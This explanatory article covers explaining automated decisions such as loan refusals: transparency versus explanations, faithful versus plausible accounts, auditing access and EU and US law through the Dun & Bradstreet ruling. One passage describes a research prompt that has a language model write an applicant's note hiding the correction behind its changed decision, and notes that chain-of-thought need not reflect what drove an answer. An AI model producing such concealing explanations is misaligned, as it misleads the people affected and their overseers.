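# Explaining automated decisions: system transparency versus answers to specific questions

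## Automated decisions and the questions people ask about them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes from recorded information, with little or no human involvement in each case. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and public agencies use them to allocate benefits. Lending can be almost fully automated. Upstart, a US company that supplies lending models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported in February 2026 that over 90% of its loans go through without human intervention on its side.

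Someone who wants to understand an automated decision can ask for transparency or for an explanation. Transparency means disclosure of how the system works in general (its code, formula, data, design or internal operation). An explanation is a human-readable account of how particular facts led to a particular outcome. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues argued in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that the law mostly needs explanations.

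### From facts to a score to a decision

At its simplest, an automated decision system is a function that takes a list of facts about a person and returns an outcome. Each fact is called a feature, such as income or the number of missed payments. The system usually computes a number, called a score, from the features and then compares it with a fixed threshold.

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on three features. It gives 2 points for every €10,000 of income (so €5,000 is worth 1 point) and 1 point for every year of credit history, and subtracts 3 points for every missed payment. It approves anyone who scores at least 10 points.

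score = 2 × (income ÷ €10,000) + years of credit history − 3 × missed payments

An applicant earns €30,000, has 4 years of credit history and has missed 1 payment. Her score is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7, and the lender refuses her.

The decision carries much less information than the score. An applicant with 9 points and an applicant with −2 receive the same refusal, and neither can tell from it how close they came to approval. The score can also change without changing the decision. Another year of credit history would bring this applicant to 8 points, but she would still be refused the loan.

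Real scores can look much like this one. The German credit bureau SCHUFA has introduced a score from 100 to 999 that adds up points for twelve criteria, and it has published the points. A person with no payment defaults gets 264 points for that criterion. A person who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 one year after settlement and 152 after two. If a default is still unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only informs the company that a default exists. SCHUFA does not set the threshold for approval. A bank makes its own decision using the score and other data, so the applicant may know her exact score and still not know what score she needed.

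### What people want to know

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) tried to sort the questions people ask about AI systems. They started from the questions that existing explanation techniques could answer, then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM about what users of their products wanted to know. Three of their nine categories concern the system's training data, output and performance, and a fourth concerns how the system works overall. The other five are about single cases: why this result, why not a different one, what if some fact changed, what would have to change to get a different result, and how much could change without altering the result. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The evidence is second-hand, because the interviewees were reporting what users asked. The products were also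 mostly tools for analysis and decision support, and a doctor who uses one is in a different position from a person it assesses.

People affected by automated decisions seem to ask about more than the result. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people who could be affected by an algorithm for job-seekers, recorded 69 questions about the background of the system's development and deployment. It also recorded questions about who would use the system, who was responsible for introducing it, and whether numbers can validly represent a person's attributes.

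The imaginary lender's formula is short enough that we can check how much publishing it would explain. The questions below could come from the applicant, an auditor examining the lender's practice, or a court hearing her complaint.

| Question | Who might ask | What the published formula offers |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a missed payment cost? | Auditor | The answer itself: 3 points |
| Is nationality one of the features? | Court | The answer itself: no |
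| Would she have got the loan without the missed payment? | Applicant, court | The answer after one sum: yes, with 6 + 4 = 10 points |
| What income would have been enough? | Applicant | The answer after solving for income: €45,000 |
| Why did her neighbour get a loan on the same income? | Applicant | Half of the answer; the neighbour's other features are missing |
| What was the main reason for the refusal? | Applicant, court | The numbers, but no rule for ranking them |
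| Did she really miss that payment? | Applicant | Nothing; the answer is in the payment records |
| Do people with 10 points repay more often than people with 7? | Auditor | Nothing; the answer is in the repayment data |
| Did the lender apply this formula to her? | Court | Nothing; the answer is in the lender's logs |

Some of these questions are harder than they look. The formula has no term for nationality, but people who have recently moved to a country tend to have a short credit history there. Determining whether the rule puts them at a disadvantage requires information about the population of applicants as well as the three coefficients.

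The question about the main reason is harder still to answer, even with full information. Someone who earns €60,000, has the same 4 years of history and has missed no payments gets 16 points, 9 more than the applicant, and income accounts for 6 of the 9. Someone who earns the same €30,000 as she does but has 10 years of history and no missed payments also gets 16 points, but here credit history accounts for 6 of the 9 and income for none. Both calculations are correct, so the main reason depends on whom she is compared with. Lenders in the United States must still answer the question, because the law requires them to give a refused applicant the "principal reasons", as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

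Questions about SCHUFA's new score give some idea of what people still ask once a formula is public. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), draws on cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. People wanted to know which factors had lowered their rating and how they could raise it. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts could not see why he had 695 points. Another person asked, "What does my home have to do with my finances?"

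A patient reader could work out some of this from the points tables, such as which criteria leave room for improvement. The tables can't resolve other complaints. Several people's ratings dropped when the new system replaced the old one, although their behaviour hadn't changed, and the tables can't explain the drop because they contain only the new system's points. The question about the home calls for a justification, which means evidence that moving house is linked to unpaid bills. The federation warns that advisers wrote up especially striking cases, so the review can't show how common any of these complaints are.

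A company may also use a different score from the one the public formula describes. SCHUFA said that around 25 percent of companies had switched from its older industry scores to the new one, and expected around 50 percent to have done so by the end of 2026. According to an investigation covered in September 2026 by ntv's *Bericht* (2026), SCHUFA also works with credit scores that consumers cannot see. For anyone whose lender relies on one of those, the public formula is accurate but doesn't describe how their score was calculated.

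### Why learned models are harder to read

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses the term simulatability for models whose every calculation a person can work through in reasonable time, given the input and the model's numbers. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but the imaginary lender's formula surely qualifies because it takes only a few sums. Researchers still use this test. For example, Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, limit the depth of decision trees (models that work through a branching series of questions) so that a person can follow them.

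Many current systems are learned models, whose scoring rules nobody writes by hand. A developer supplies records of past loans, including each borrower's features and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the records well. New records can change those numbers. According to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*, the company enlarged its training data by matching past applicants to similar loans they had taken out elsewhere.

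Such a model is hard to read because of its size, but interactions between its features may be a bigger obstacle. In the lender's formula, a missed payment lowers everyone's score by 3 points. In a learned model, it may lower the score a lot for someone with two years of credit history and hardly at all for someone with twenty, so its effect is no longer a single number. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, any of which could interact, as could groups of three or four. Billa et al. treat being able to examine each component on its own as a separate virtue of a model. They note that some models with interactions keep this virtue, because each interaction is a separate term that a person can plot and understand without the rest. A model that blends all its features at every stage of the calculation has no such terms.

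The features a system uses may mean little to a person. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that takes in tens of thousands of variables about a patient's diagnoses, drugs and procedures, whereas a doctor would group many of them under a word like "sepsis". A printout of everything such a system computed would be of no use to the patient.

A single decision can be easier to follow than the model as a whole. A decision tree with twenty yes-or-no questions along every path has more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to inspect, but the path for one applicant is only twenty questions long. Most learned models have no such path, so people rely on a separate method to explain a decision, and the explanation it produces may not be true.

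### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the lender's letter to the applicant gives "insufficient savings" as the reason for the refusal. The explanation is plausible, since she has few savings and lenders care about savings, and she believes it. But it is false, because savings are not among the three features.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations for systems that process language. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either one without the other. Suppose a model had learned to mark down applications that arrive after midnight. A letter that gave this as the reason would be faithful, but most recipients would think it was a mistake.

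In their example of the danger, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual basis for the prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because the judge acts on it, whereas a poor one would at least put the judge on guard.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations can't measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Nor do better results among a system's users show that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the parts of a text that supposedly led to its answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn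 to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance improves, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the model reached its answers.

They also reject the idea that an explanation is either faithful or not. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so a critic can always find a case where it doesn't match the model. They propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and kinds of input.

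Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness slightly differently, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. This shifts the focus from process to behaviour. One program could compute the lender's score by multiplying and adding, and another could look it up in an enormous table, yet both would give every applicant the same score. The sentence "without the missed payment you would have got the loan" would be true of both. An outsider can also test behaviour by changing the input and watching the output. Even so, Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

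### Language models

A large language model is a learned model that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train it further to follow instructions. A lender could give it an applicant's details in ordinary sentences and ask for a decision, a letter explaining the decision, or both.

At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, means the same application can produce "approved" on one run and "denied" on the next. An operator can set the software to always take the most probable token, which removes most of the variation. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the text so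 far, so this reasoning can affect the answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it includes everything that affected it.

Language models are best at producing fluent text, so the gap between how plausible and how faithful their explanations are is especially wide. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this imbalance partly to how developers train the models and adds that most evaluations of the models' self-explanations measure only plausibility.

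A research prompt in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the gap. It gives the model the role of a loan expert, states that its previous decision on an application was wrong, and requests a diagnosis of the error, a new decision and a polite note to the applicant. The note must read as though this were the first evaluation. Since the only permitted decisions are "approved" and "denied", telling the model that its last decision was wrong largely determines the new one. The note will discuss the applicant's finances and may be sensible, even contain good advice, but the instructions rule out any mention of the correction that prompted the change.

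## Why explaining a decision differs from opening the system

When Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote, people commonly described AI systems as black boxes that nobody could explain. Some also worried that a duty to explain would expose trade secrets or push companies towards less accurate systems. The group, made up of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked at what US law demands of people who have to explain a decision, then asked whether a computer system could meet the same demand.

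### What people have to explain

US law varies a lot in when it requires an explanation. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons, but a jury need not. The content of explanations varies much less. An explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular fact influenced the outcome, which means answering at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
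- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

A list of the main factors lets a court check that a judge considered the child's interests in a custody case, or that race played no part in a prosecution. Asking whether changing one factor would have changed the decision helps when that factor has both proper and improper uses. The group's example was race in college admissions, which US law then allowed universities to consider within limits. Comparing similar cases tests consistency. A bank may consider income, but it shouldn't rely on it heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for a similar one.

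Explanations also take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that society demands an explanation when three conditions are met. First, the decision must have affected someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses a client's money may owe an explanation, but one who loses only his own savings does not. Second, knowing about an error must be of some use, for example because the injured person could get compensation. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error, such as a surgeon postponing an operation because of the phase of the moon or a lender treating two apparently identical applicants differently. All three conditions are matters of degree, and a serious injury can make up for weak evidence of an error.

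The imaginary lender's applicant easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder for her to meet, because a bare refusal gives her little reason to suspect a mistake, and she may need an explanation to discover that she had grounds to ask for one. US credit law avoids this problem by entitling refused applicants to the principal reasons whether or not they suspect a mistake.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare computers with brains. People explain their decisions without describing the signals that passed between their neurons, and nobody could make sense of such a description anyway. The group argues that the same is true of the flow of bits through a computer. For legal purposes, the explanation needs to address the specific decision instead, and software has some advantages over people in providing one. An engineer can rerun a case with one fact changed, which nobody can do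 with a judge. People are also notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons after the event. The group concluded that, for the time being, AI systems should meet the same standard of explanation as people.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, object that this comparison overlooks why the law makes people give reasons. They identify four purposes: better and more just decisions, due process, respect for the people on both sides as autonomous agents, and greater authority for the decision maker. Giving reasons improves decisions through its effect on the person deciding. A judge who has to write down her reasons will think more carefully, but asking a model for an explanation afterwards doesn't change the score it computed. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations from AI systems serve the first three purposes badly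 and the fourth very well. They worry that an explanation that only adds authority can make people accept a bad decision.

Having to explain decisions can influence the people who choose a model's features and decide whether to use it, although it won't change how the model processes a case. A lender that knows applicants will see the reasons for each refusal has a motive to drop any feature it would be embarrassed to name. An applicant can also use an explanation to dispute a false record, whether a person or a program relied on it.

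### A separate explanation system

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that regulators treat the explanation system as distinct from the decision system. The decision system takes an applicant's features, x, and returns a prediction, ŷ. The explanation system takes the same features and produces a rule that a person can read. That rule gives its own prediction, ỹ, and the two predictions should match for this applicant and when her features change slightly.

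Suppose the imaginary lender replaced its formula with a learned model. For the refused applicant, the explanation system might produce the rule "refuse if there is a missed payment, otherwise approve". A checker could remove the missed payment from her application, run the model again and see whether it approves her. The rule has to explain her case (local explanation) and hold when the facts change a little (counterfactual faithfulness), but it doesn't have to hold for everyone. In the group's medical example, an explanation about a frail, elderly patient should also fit a similar patient who is less frail, but it doesn't have to fit a young cancer patient.

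This separation lets a regulator measure how often ŷ and ỹ disagree and identify the cases in which they do. The law could then require a system to be explainable in a certain proportion of cases and allow more complex logic in the few that need it. This would disadvantage the people in those few cases. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), worry that people with unusual circumstances may be the most likely to ask for an explanation and the most likely to get a poor one, though they note a lack of research on who asks.

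The separation also eases worries about trade secrets. An examiner can test whether race affected a loan decision by submitting the same application twice with only the race changed. If the outcomes differ, race played a role. If that role was improper, the law requires no further explanation, and the company can look for the cause in private. Edwards and Veale make a similar point about explanation systems that learn a simple model by querying a complex one. Such a system needs no access to the code, and a rival who collected its explanations could copy the original model only for people similar to those in the explained cases. The protection isn't complete, because researchers have shown that someone with enough money can reconstruct a model by querying it many times. Companies also still plead secrecy, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025.

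### What developers must prepare in advance

A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can often supply them later if a patient sues. A computer system keeps no record of a decision unless its designers have arranged for one, and they may have good reasons not to, such as privacy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore concede that before the system makes its first decision, someone must plan to store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs.

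They add, only in brackets, that transparency may be required to verify these records, but this is a significant concession. If a lender replays a refused application from its logs, the applicant has to trust that the logs are complete and that the replay uses the same model as the original decision. Nobody can establish either from the explanation alone. Even if the lender can explain the decision without opening the system to the applicant, someone may need to inspect part of it before she can trust the explanation.

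Developers also need to know in advance which terms an explanation will use. They need many labelled examples to connect raw inputs, such as medical codes or pixels, to words like "diabetes" or "age". They can prepare if a regulation lists the relevant terms, but in a lawsuit the parties may discover only afterwards that age matters. Without a record of the applicants' ages, nobody can check whether the system was using other information as a stand-in for age.

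The group accepts that a company can show its system doesn't discriminate by race only if it is allowed to collect data on race, under rules that restrict the data to testing. If the data don't exist, the parties might agree on a substitute, or a court could draw an inference against the company for failing to keep them.

This preparation costs money, and the expense is hardest on small companies. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wouldn't require an explanation for a toaster's decision that the bread is ready. But for loans, they think society may reasonably accept a slightly less accurate system if it can be checked for discrimination.

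### Statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees

Explanation is only one way to hold a system to account. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare it with two others.

Statistical evidence measures how a system performs over many cases. Investigators can compare an automatic landing system's safety record with that of human pilots, or check whether a lender approves men more often than otherwise similar women. This works well when people can say in advance what a good outcome is and can accept some bad outcomes while the evidence accumulates. It can reveal subtle discrimination that no individual case would show, but it can't establish whether a particular decision was wrong.

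A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system has a certain property. People trust encryption because of such proofs, and a lottery can be provably fair even though nobody can explain why one ticket won. The group regards these proofs as the gold standard where they are possible, but they require an exact specification of both the problem and the solution, which most real decisions lack.

Explanation suits the remaining situations, where the aims are not fully specified and the inputs may contain errors. All three tools could be useful with the imaginary lender. A proof could establish that its software applies the 10-point threshold to everyone, and repayment statistics could show whether the threshold makes sense. But if the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name, she is unlikely to learn this from either. She needs to be told that a missed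 payment led to her refusal.

### Whether the rule is justified

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand it even when they can inspect it. It is nonintuitive if they can understand its rules but can't see why those rules should make sense. Explanation addresses inscrutability, but Selbst and Barocas argue that it does much less to address nonintuitiveness, and that a person who wants to know whether a decision was justified is usually complaining about nonintuitiveness.

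One study found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. If an employer built this into a hiring system, a rejected candidate could receive an accurate explanation that named her browser and still not know whether the rule was fair.

People usually judge the rule by intuition, which sometimes works. One model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Anyone with some medical knowledge could see that something was wrong, and the pattern turned out to exist because asthma patients watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and received more intensive treatment. But if the model had linked survival to skin cancer, doctors would have had no obvious explanation, and it would have been a mistake to either trust or dismiss the pattern for that reason.

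Intuition can also make a false story convincing. In one experiment, a model that distinguished wolves from huskies was mainly detecting snow in the background of the photographs. The story would have sounded plausible with either animal in the snow, and Selbst and Barocas admit that, while writing about the experiment, they disagreed over which it was until they looked it up.

They propose documenting the problem a model's developers set out to solve, the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Companies could publish this record as an impact assessment or keep it private until a court asked for it. They also criticise the growing interest in explanations that tell people how to get a better result. Such advice takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected.

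The best reply is that much of the law can be applied without deciding whether a rule is wise. If a statute forbids lenders to use race, showing that race changed the outcome is enough, with no appeal to intuition. Even where no law covers a rule, people have to know what the rule is before they can argue about it, as the legal scholar Pauline Kim has pointed out. But Selbst and Barocas are still right in many cases, including the complaint to the German advice centre about the home. Even proof that moving house predicts unpaid bills wouldn't show that a lender should be allowed to use it.

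### Faults that a single case doesn't reveal

Edwards and Veale doubt that individual explanations are the right way to address harms to groups. Suppose a lender refuses a thousand recent immigrants and truthfully tells each one that the reason was a short credit history. None of them can tell from this explanation that the lender refuses immigrants three times as often as other applicants with the same ability to repay.

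In a later article, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) add that rights of this kind put the work on the person with the least time and expertise. Europeans have long had a right to see the data that companies hold on them, but those who use it effectively are mainly journalists and insiders who know how the company organises its records. An explanation may also come too late to help the person who asked for it. Edwards and Veale compare these rights to online privacy policies, which people accept without reading and which mostly legitimise what the company does. They call the corresponding danger for explanations a "transparency fallacy". In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) summarise the worry that poor automated decisions will become acceptable as long as the affected person gets some explanation, even one that does not help them challenge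 the decision.

Edwards and Veale think people who combine their explanations to look for patterns are unlikely to succeed without much better legal and technical support. In one project they describe, volunteers installed a tool to track targeted political advertisements during a British election, but the resulting count was partial and unrepresentative. They put more hope in assessments before a system goes into use and in regulators or civil society groups with the power to examine the whole system.

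This is a strong case against relying on explanations alone, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues didn't propose that. An audit that finds a lender fair on average doesn't help an applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's missed payment, so she still needs an individual right to an explanation. Audits and explanations can also work together. In US cases about employment, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to oblige the decision maker to explain itself, so applicants don't have to detect the pattern from their own letters.

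### When the explainer has something to lose

We have assumed so far that whoever explains a decision wants to explain it well. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish settings where this is likely from those where it isn't. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want the software to work. A bank and an applicant it has refused have opposing interests, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision. Most legal uses of explanation resemble the bank's situation.

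The bank can usually choose among several true explanations, so it doesn't need to lie. Imagine that the lender from the previous section also subtracts 3 points from anyone who lives in a certain district. An applicant there earns €30,000, has 4 years of credit history and has missed no payments. Her score is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7, and the lender refuses her. It writes to her that she would have got the loan with an income of €45,000. This is true, since her score would then be 9 + 4 − 3 = 10. She would also have got the loan on her present income if she lived outside the district, but the lender doesn't want to mention that.

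Real systems offer far more explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues trained a common type of black-box model on a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. They also compared two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions on a set of diabetes data, and found that the explanations could differ considerably even for a person about whom the models agreed. A company with several equally accurate models could therefore choose between them partly by which one produces the most convenient explanations. It can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the people with whom the method compares an applicant.

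Bordt and colleagues conclude that for a complicated model there is generally no unique true reason for a decision, so an outsider can't object that the company has given the wrong one. Other researchers have shown that a company can deliberately make its explanations misleading. But a company's choice among honest explanations is harder to challenge than deception, because each of them may be defensible.

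A good reply is that the applicant can limit the lender's choice of answers by asking a specific question. "What were the main factors?" can be answered in many ways, but "Would I have got the loan at a different address?" has one correct answer for a given system and set of facts. The other two questions on the Harvard group's list can be made this specific too, and the hundred counterfactuals in the German data don't make any such answer ambiguous. However, the applicant has to think of asking about her address, which is a lot to expect if she doesn't know that the lender uses it. A published list of features would help her, and would require only modest transparency.

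Regulators could also fix the explanation method and its settings in advance. Bordt and colleagues see no objective grounds for preferring one plausible method to another. That may not matter much here, since even a partly arbitrary common rule would stop a lender from picking a different method for each awkward case. The lender would still be free to choose the model.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, would rather avoid after-the-fact explanations. They recommend using models that people can interpret directly, where appropriate, even if the system may be less accurate as a result. Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for any society unwilling to leave the company any discretion. An interpretable model would let everyone see the district deduction, but it wouldn't settle every dispute, because even the lender's three-feature formula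 gave no unique main reason for a refusal.

### What an outside checker needs

An applicant who asks the lender a specific question cannot tell whether the answer is true. Someone else has to check it, and what they can establish depends on the access they have.

The lender would have the least to do if applicants pooled the decisions and explanations they had received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases an auditor would need to check explanations this way. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and a region, the set of similar people to whom the rule applies. An auditor tests the rule by counting how often it disagrees with the system for other people in the region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. When one person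 in a thousand falls within a region, the auditor has to collect about a thousand cases to find each person to compare.

The regions can be much smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example with d features in which, at certain points, any explanation of a common type is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or applies to a region containing no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. For 20 features, this is less than one person in a billion. They built the example to make this point, and they think some explanations based on a few features in a table can still be checked. For complex systems, though, applicants who pool their letters can't rule out that the company made the explanations up.

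An examiner who can submit invented applications is much better placed, because she can create as many near-copies of one applicant as she likes instead of waiting for similar people to apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this access, known as black-box access, should be the minimum for any audit. It also points out that AI systems suit such tests because a program is much easier to query repeatedly than a firm's human recruiters are.

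Bordt and colleagues go further and conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." An examiner who wants to know whether a lender discriminates can test its decisions on applicants she chooses and ignore the lender's explanations. There is some evidence that explanations can still save her work. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), they significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the theoretical benefit varied greatly between types of explanation. The paper left auditing with incorrect explanations to future research, so the result is little help where the company may be supplying false ones. Applicants usually can't query the system, so they still need explanations of their own cases.

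Some questions can't be answered by querying the system alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes white-box access, which covers a model's internal numbers and calculations, from outside-the-box access, which covers things like training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. The documentation that Selbst and Barocas want falls under outside-the-box access. The table applies these distinctions to the lender, with a separate row for the stored records of each decision.

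| What the checker can see or do | What she can find out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Collect past decisions and explanations | Whether they are consistent, if there are enough similar cases | Whether the explanations are true, in most complex systems |
| Submit invented applications | Whether changing one fact changes the outcome; how the system treats different groups | Whether this system made the original decision |
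| Replay stored applications on the stored model | Whether the recorded facts lead to the recorded outcome | Whether the facts were true and the records genuine |
| Inspect the code and the model's internal numbers | How the system computes its decisions and explanations | Why the developers chose this design |
| Read the training data, documentation and internal tests | What evidence the developers had for the rule | Whether that evidence justifies using it |

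Companies rarely volunteer the access in the lower rows. *Access Denied* (2025) cites research that identifies insufficient access as the main weakness of algorithm audits. Cryptography may offer a way to check some of a company's claims without revealing its model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues designed the system in *ExpProof* (2025) as a response to Bordt and colleagues. They were concerned that a company could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change the model after an audit.

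In this scheme, the company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one model without revealing the model's internal numbers. It can commit to the settings of the explanation method in the same way. With each decision, the applicant receives an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which her computer can use to check that the company calculated the explanation from the committed model by the agreed method. In tests with small neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

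This would stop a lender from switching models or settings to suit a particular applicant. The lender could still choose a convenient model before committing to it, and the agreed method could still give a poor account of that model. The proof also covers only the calculation, so an explanation based on someone else's missed payment would pass the check.

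## What the law requires to be explained

A refused applicant's rights depend on where she lives and, in the European Union, on how much a human took part in the decision. The two most important EU laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and federal rules called Regulation B set out what lenders must do to comply with it. The table sorts the main provisions by whether they require transparency, an explanation or both.

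| Provision | Decisions covered | Transparency | Explanation of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Yes, without a request | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same | Yes, on request | Yes, on request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes them | Only the system's role in the decision | Yes, its main elements |
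| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals and other adverse credit decisions, automated or not | No | Yes, the principal reasons |

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

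Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" to the list of safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't mention explanations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create obligations by themselves. The binding articles are vaguer. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions when the companies obtain their data, and Article 15 lets people request the same information later.

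Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They stressed that recital 71 isn't binding, and that companies have to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before making any decision, when they can only describe how their system works in general. They argued that Article 15, which uses the same words, gives people the same general description, so the GDPR required companies to be transparent about their systems but not to explain particular decisions.

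The main argument for a right to explanation is that a person can't make much use of her right to contest a decision unless she understands, at least to some extent, how the company reached it (as summarised in *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025). France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to explanation into their national laws before the dispute was settled. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc judged that the balance had shifted towards such a right even before the EU's highest court ruled on the question.

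### A phone contract for €10 a month

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the court calls CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because it was entitled to protect its trade secrets.

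It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Even if this was true, she could not tell from it whether her age or her address had raised or lowered her score.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in a final judgment that the company had broken the GDPR, but CK still had no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, rejected her request. It said the company had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court.

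To enforce the judgment, that court had to specify what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

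With these, CK could have recalculated her own score. The expert added a list of scores that the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

There was good reason to check the assessment behind the refusal. It had treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month, yet according to the information the company gave her, her credit standing was very good.

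The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which paused it while deciding another case, about the credit agency SCHUFA. In the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, a scoring company could have argued that it only supplied a number, and the phone operator could have argued that it didn't know how the number was produced.

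### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court gave its answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). It began with the wording of Article 15, which differs slightly between the EU's languages. The English version uses "logic", the Czech version a word for "procedure", and the Polish version a word for "principles". The Court combined the Czech and Polish wordings and concluded that the article covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to reach a result.

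The Court then held that the main purpose of this information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. In paragraph 57, it drew on recital 71 and concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation has to cover both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. People can therefore ask for system transparency and for an explanation of their own case, and Wachter and colleagues' reading of Article 15 no longer holds.

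Paragraph 58 requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied". In effect, the explanation must be faithful, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not meet the requirement.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Under paragraph 59, neither sending the person a complex mathematical formula nor describing every step of the process in detail is enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), omits the word "complex" and rejects "the mere communication of an algorithm". The difference could matter to the imaginary lender, whose formula has only three terms. Giving someone that formula and her own points for each term might well be a sufficient explanation. The same disclosure for a learned model with a thousand features would clearly fail.

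According to paragraph 61, the complexity of a company's model doesn't relieve the company of its duty to explain, and the person must be able to understand which of her personal data it used.

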